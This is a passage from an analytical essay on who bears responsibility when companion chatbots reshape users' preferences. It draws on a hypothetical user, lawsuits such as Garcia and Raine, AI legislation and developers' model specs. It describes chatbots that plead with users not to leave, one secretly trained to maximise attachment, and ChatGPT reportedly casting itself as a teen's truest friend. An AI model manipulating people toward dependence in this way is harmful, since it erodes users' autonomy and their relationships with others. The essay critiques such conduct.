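| The only approval came from the product's influence | Weakens it | Leaves no defence if there was no valid agreement beforehand |
| Leaving became too costly | Weakens it | Defeats it for later months if the company created the cost to keep users |
| The product changed | Defeats it alone | Only for a major new influence, until the user agrees |
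| Other people bear the harm | Does not answer their complaints | It may still answer the user's |

Conditions that each only weaken the defence can defeat it in combination. If a user drifted into a change, the company can point to the user's later approval. If the product also produced that approval, the company can still say that the user was free to leave. But if leaving had also become very hard, the company can't point to any time when the user understood the change and could easily have refused it.

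### Four versions of Noor's case

Suppose first that the company publishes its findings, shows Noor each month how many evenings Noor has spent with the chatbot instead of friends, and lets Noor cancel in one step with a plain goodbye. Noor reads all this and still comes to prefer the chatbot. Both defences then succeed. Noor may regret the change one day, but people can regret a choice without having been wronged by whoever offered it. Noor's sister can still complain about the broken promise. She can also tell Noor what she has noticed, although by Akhlaghi's standard she shouldn't claim to know what the new life is like for Noor.

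In another version, the company secretly trains the chatbot to maximize attachment, because it has found that lonely users respond best when the chatbot seems to need them. Noor's consent doesn't cover this, because the company concealed an important effect and exploited a known weakness. Noor's autonomy doesn't excuse the company, but it is still a reason not to take the chatbot away. The company should disclose what it did, stop doing it and let Noor decide whether to stay. If Noor then asks for the old version back, that request deserves some weight, and it would deserve more if Noor still wanted the old version after a few weeks without the chatbot.

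If Noor is fourteen, full disclosure would not make Noor's consent to an attachment product valid. If Noor lied about being eighteen, the company may be less to blame, provided it made a serious effort to check, but the lie wouldn't make a child competent to consent. The company would have much less excuse if Noor talked about homework and teachers every evening. Noor's parents may set limits that would be intrusive for an adult, although they should give Noor more say as Noor gets older. They could reasonably allow a chatbot that teaches conversation and doesn't pretend to need Noor.

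Finally, suppose Noor is an adult and asks to be changed. Tired of waiting for friends to call, Noor tells the chatbot, "Help me to need people less." This is the best case for the autonomy defence, because Noor is deliberately choosing to find out what such a life would be like. Friends who think it a sad ambition would need strong reasons to prevent it. But the company doesn't have to help, because Noor's right to choose without interference doesn't include a right to assistance.

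If the company does agree, Noor's consent covers only what Noor asked for. If, after six months, Noor is content to spend an evening alone with the chatbot switched off, the company has done roughly what Noor wanted. But if Noor is content only while the chatbot is on, Noor now needs the product instead of friends, and never asked for that.

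## How ethics and law divide responsibility between user and developer

If Noor is to blame for breaking the promise, that doesn't by itself make the company less to blame for the preference behind it, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. Two burglars who carry a stolen piano down the stairs together are each fully responsible for the theft.

The same fact can increase a company's blame and reduce a user's without one change causing the other. If a company hides a feature that makes its chatbot hard to leave, the hiding makes the company's conduct worse. It also leaves the user knowing less, which may make the user's conduct more excusable. Such cases can make blame look like a fixed total divided between the two, but the user's blame falls because of the user's ignorance, and would fall just as far if nobody had known about the feature.

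Other facts increase both parties' blame. Suppose the company sends Noor a monthly report showing how many evenings have moved from friends to the chatbot, and the chatbot still pleads with Noor to stay at every goodbye. Noor now renews with better information, so neglecting the sister is harder to excuse. The company is also more to blame, because it knows what the pleading does to Noor and lets it continue.

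It also doesn't always help the company that Noor made the final decision. A firm that installs a faulty burglar alarm can't defend itself by pointing out that the burglar chose to break in. Likewise, a company that designs a farewell message to make people stay can't treat their staying as unrelated.

### Blame, repair and future duties

Compensation, like a restaurant bill, has a fixed total to divide. If Noor needs counselling that costs $1,200, the payments should add up to $1,200. Many American courts divide such losses by percentage of fault, so if a jury assigned Noor 25% of the fault, the company would owe $900.

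These percentages divide the cost among the parties, so they must add up to 100. They don't measure how badly each party behaved, though they are easy to misread that way. Suppose a second company, as much at fault as the first, supplied the model behind the chatbot. The jury might now put 40% on each company and 20% on Noor. Noor's share would then fall by a fifth, although Noor did exactly the same things for the same reasons.

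Apologies can't be divided in this way. Noor can't offer the sister a partial apology on the grounds that the company owes the rest. Matheson also argued that someone can still owe an apology after blame has ended.

Duties about the future depend less on past fault than on who can prevent the next harm and how hard that would be for them. Noor can set a time limit before the next promise falls due. Only the company can change the product for everyone else, and it would have a duty to do so even if it had discovered the problem by accident. The table covers the version of the case in which the chatbot pleads with users who try to leave and Noor was in control that evening.

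| | Noor | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | For breaking the promise, and for renewing after noticing the change | For the pleading, including towards users who ignored it |
| Repair | An apology to the sister and an effort to make up for the evening | Telling Noor what it did, a refund, and help with the costs of leaving |
| Future duties | Setting limits before making serious promises | Removing the pleading and checking on users who withdraw from other people |

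Whether the company owes the sister anything is less clear. It never dealt with her, and an evening's disappointment is a small loss. If she had been relying on Noor for a lift to hospital, and the company knew that its chatbot often kept people from meeting such commitments, she would have a much better claim.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Courts have had few chances to decide how far a user's choice protects a chatbot company. The fullest discussion so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an order issued by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida on 21 May 2025. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case before any evidence had been tested, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide whether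 they could support a legal claim. The order therefore doesn't establish that the app harmed Sewell.

The company's main legal argument resembled the autonomy defence. It argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, gives users a right to receive what its characters say. The court allowed the company to assert its users' rights, much as an earlier court had let a beer seller challenge a law that kept young men from buying beer. But the company also had to show that the output was speech, and the judge was "not prepared to hold" that it was at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model express something, as speech does.

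FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech group, calls the court's analysis of this point cursory and notes that courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some force, since people use chatbots to read and explore ideas, and a reader's interest in a text doesn't obviously depend on who or what wrote it. Yet even if the output is speech, that wouldn't protect every decision about the app, such as the decision not to check users' ages.

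The court made a similar distinction when it decided whether the app was a product. American law holds makers strictly liable for defective products, even without proof of carelessness, but it doesn't usually treat ideas or words as products. The court let the claims proceed only where they concerned the app's design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, rather than the ideas the characters expressed. This distinction may be hard to apply to a companion chatbot. A typing indicator is clearly part of the design, but a declaration of love is something the chatbot says and may also be something its developers trained it to say.

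Two smaller points in the order concern consent. Garcia cancelled any contract her son had made as a minor, and the court let her pursue the company for what it had gained from him, which she said included his monthly fees and personal data. She also claimed that the company had failed to warn of the danger. The defendants replied that she hadn't alleged that she supervised Sewell's use of technology or usually read warnings. The judge knew of no rule that required her to allege either, but also wrote that people who ignore a warning, or who already know the risks, can't win a failure-to-warn claim. A warning that most people would skip could therefore help a company defend itself. An adult who became attached to a companion app today would probably have a weaker claim than someone who did so in 2023, because the risk is now widely known. That wouldn't apply if the harm came from a feature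 the company had hidden.

The court also held that a company that creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has a duty to take precautions. It allowed claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly helped to distribute it, so more than one company could be responsible for the harm.

The parties settled the case before a jury heard it, which left the legal question unresolved. IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that court filings in January 2026 revealed an agreement to settle it, along with related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. According to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, the companies did not disclose the terms of the settlement with Garcia or admit liability.

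### OpenAI's answer in Raine

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, when he was sixteen, and died by suicide the following April. His parents' complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges defective design, negligence and failure to warn. They also describe a change in whom he confided in. In transcripts the family gave to PolitiFact, Adam told ChatGPT that it was his only friend, apart perhaps from his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the side Adam chose to show, while it had seen everything and was still his friend.

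OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said in a court filing that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. The company added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats. It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal.

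The argument from risk factors is about causation, and it might succeed on the facts. But Adam's earlier suffering doesn't show that ChatGPT made no difference. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that in California, a negligent party can be liable if its conduct was "a substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. There can be more than one such factor, just as an icy road and bald tyres may both contribute to a crash. The 100 referrals could help either side, because they are evidence that the safeguards worked as intended and also that the system kept detecting danger in conversations that continued.

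OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, quotes the filing, which lists "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" among the causes. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used the chatbot in the very way it was programmed to act.

This is almost the reverse of the consent defence, since OpenAI is saying that Adam did something it had not agreed to. Terms of use can matter. A company that forbids customers to drive its lawnmower on the motorway has a good defence if one does, but a weaker one if the mower can detect that it is on the motorway and keeps going. A company also can't easily call a use unforeseeable when its own terms mention it, and a distressed teenager is especially unlikely to be guided by those terms. This doesn't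 prove the family's allegations, but it suggests that breaking the terms shouldn't settle the case by itself.

### The cases still to be decided

In February 2026, a California court ordered the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026), including Raine (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. If the judge agrees that it isn't a product, the strict liability claims could fail, regardless of what the users chose.

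The pending case that reveals the most about dividing responsibility concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits, one for his estate and one for hers, that both allege ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal judge to throw out the suit for Soelberg's estate because of the other one. In April 2026 the judge refused, reasoning that whether the chatbot caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's. The ruling was procedural and found nobody liable, but it keeps separate two complaints that a single division of fault would combine. If the allegations are true, it could be the case both that OpenAI wronged Soelberg and that he wronged his mother, and nothing he agreed to could have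 waived her claim.

State governments are suing as well. *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) reports that Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker early in 2026, alleging deceptive practices and "psychologically manipulative interactions with minors". Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the Florida Attorney General's complaint also seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Their main allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company called its products safe without good grounds. The states also cite flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to build dependency.

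The defence that users chose for themselves is weaker in deception suits, because these suits concern what users knew when they chose. If a state proves that a company misled the public about a risk, the company can hardly argue that the public accepted that risk.

Juries have ruled on social media, a related kind of product. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube as a child. The Nation puts the award at $6 million. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, explains that her case rested on features such as infinite scroll, not on what other people had posted. Both companies said they would appeal. Frances and colleagues mention a second jury that found against Meta around the same time for failing to protect users from predators.

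The Los Angeles jury held the companies liable for designing their apps to be hard to stop using, even though the plaintiff had repeatedly opened them herself. The verdict is weaker evidence of how a court would treat a companion app with adult users, because the plaintiff was a child when the harm began and her claim was about anxiety and other injuries to her health. Noor could show a jury a changed ranking of companions, but no illness.

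As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for harming a user through conversation. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (1 December) describes families still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Winning in court may not be enough to get a loss repaired, either. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer in a court-supervised sale. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors. Bankruptcy doesn't reduce the company's blame for anything it did wrong. A buyer would have done nothing wrong so far, but it would take over the ability to change the product and, with it, the duty to do so.

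### What legislation does to the defence

Lawmakers can change the effect of a user's agreement without waiting for these cases. They have mostly done so by requiring more disclosure to users, protecting minors, and banning some kinds of influence.

New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

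The notice corrects only the mistaken belief that the chatbot is a person. Noor has always known that it is a program, and many people with strong attachments to chatbots know this too. A notice would better inform Noor's consent if it said how the product tends to change people, or what the company trains it to achieve. So compliance shows that users were not fooled about what they were talking to, but it doesn't show that they understood what it might do to them.

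California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was. Operators must also publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and prevent the chatbot from showing the user sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under the law, these duties are in addition to any others, so compliance doesn't excuse a company from ordinary negligence claims.

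An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. It came closest to regulating how a chatbot makes adults want to return. The remaining provisions protect children and people in crisis, but give an adult like Noor little more than a notice.

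Article 5 of the EU's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if several things are true together:

1. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
2. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
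4. It causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

Neither ban has a general exception for people who agreed. The Act's preamble says the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, for instance with the patient's explicit consent, which suggests that lawmakers had considered consent and did not want a click on an app's terms to be enough. The preamble also mentions harms that build up over time, and both points favour Noor.

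The other requirements would make the ban hard to apply in Noor's case. Someone would have to show what Noor would have decided without the technique, which depends on the choice of baseline, as in the formal models of preference change. Losing touch with friends might count as significant harm, but one broken promise probably wouldn't. A chatbot could also change what Noor wants by being patient and always available, without using any technique that the article covers.

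In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion.

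A ban on design goals comes closer to addressing Noor's complaint than any of the other rules. But a company can produce dependence without aiming at it, as the ten-session example showed, and a regulator who looked only for a stated goal would miss such cases. The EU rule covers effects as well as aims, but it requires proof of significant harm.

| Rule | Disclosure | Protection of minors | Bans an influence even if the user agreed |
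|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Yes, for everyone | No separate rules | No |
| California's SB 243 | Yes | Yes | Only some content |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Not its method | Covers vulnerability due to age | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if dependence is a design goal |

One argument for limiting bans to a few techniques is that a rule against anything that makes people want a product more would also cover good novels and override the choices of adults who knowingly ask to be changed. A ban on appeals to guilt when a user tries to leave would avoid both problems.

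### Developers' own standards

Developers also publish rules for their own models. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should think and behave. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can simply provide it. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the constitution says that Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

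Taken alone, the standard of endorsement on reflection has the same weakness as any test that relies on approval, which is that the influence being judged can change what a person approves of. After eight months, Noor reflects and endorses the reliance. The constitution doesn't specify whether to use Noor's judgement at sign-up, now, or after a month away. Its advice on emotional support is more useful here because it doesn't depend on Noor's approval. A model that followed it would have encouraged Noor to keep up with friends from the first month, before the preference had changed. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Because this test checks the process, it would rule out a hidden feature even if Noor was delighted with the result. It would be less effective against slow change that nobody, including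 the model, has noticed, because the model would have nothing to feel uncomfortable about disclosing.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the company bases the document on five values, including human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Within limits that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of it.

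Suppose Noor mentions the promise to the sister and then writes, "Keep talking to me until midnight." The instruction is clear, but the chatbot helped to produce the preference behind it, so following it could mean following the chatbot's own earlier influence. Human agency might be a reason to do something else, but it could mean either respecting what Noor chooses now or protecting Noor's ability to choose differently later. A model could reasonably do both by mentioning the promise once and then accepting Noor's answer. That would work for one evening, but perhaps not for eight months of evenings, because each time Noor chooses to keep talking, the same choice becomes a little more likely the next time.

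Both standards would be easier to trust if developers checked them against judgements that their products had not influenced. A company could show new subscribers an anonymous summary of how earlier users' habits changed over eight months, and ask whether they would want that for themselves. If most newcomers objected while most long-term users approved, the company would have good reason to suspect that using the product had caused the approval. The newcomers might be wrong, just as people who have never had children can misjudge parenthood. But the company could at least tell new users about the disagreement before the product changed their preferences.

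Users normally can't sue a company just for failing to follow its own principles, but a state might be able to if those principles misled the public. The eight states' main claim against OpenAI is that its assurances of safety had no proper basis. A company could face the same accusation if it promised to respect users' agency while rewarding its models for keeping users online.
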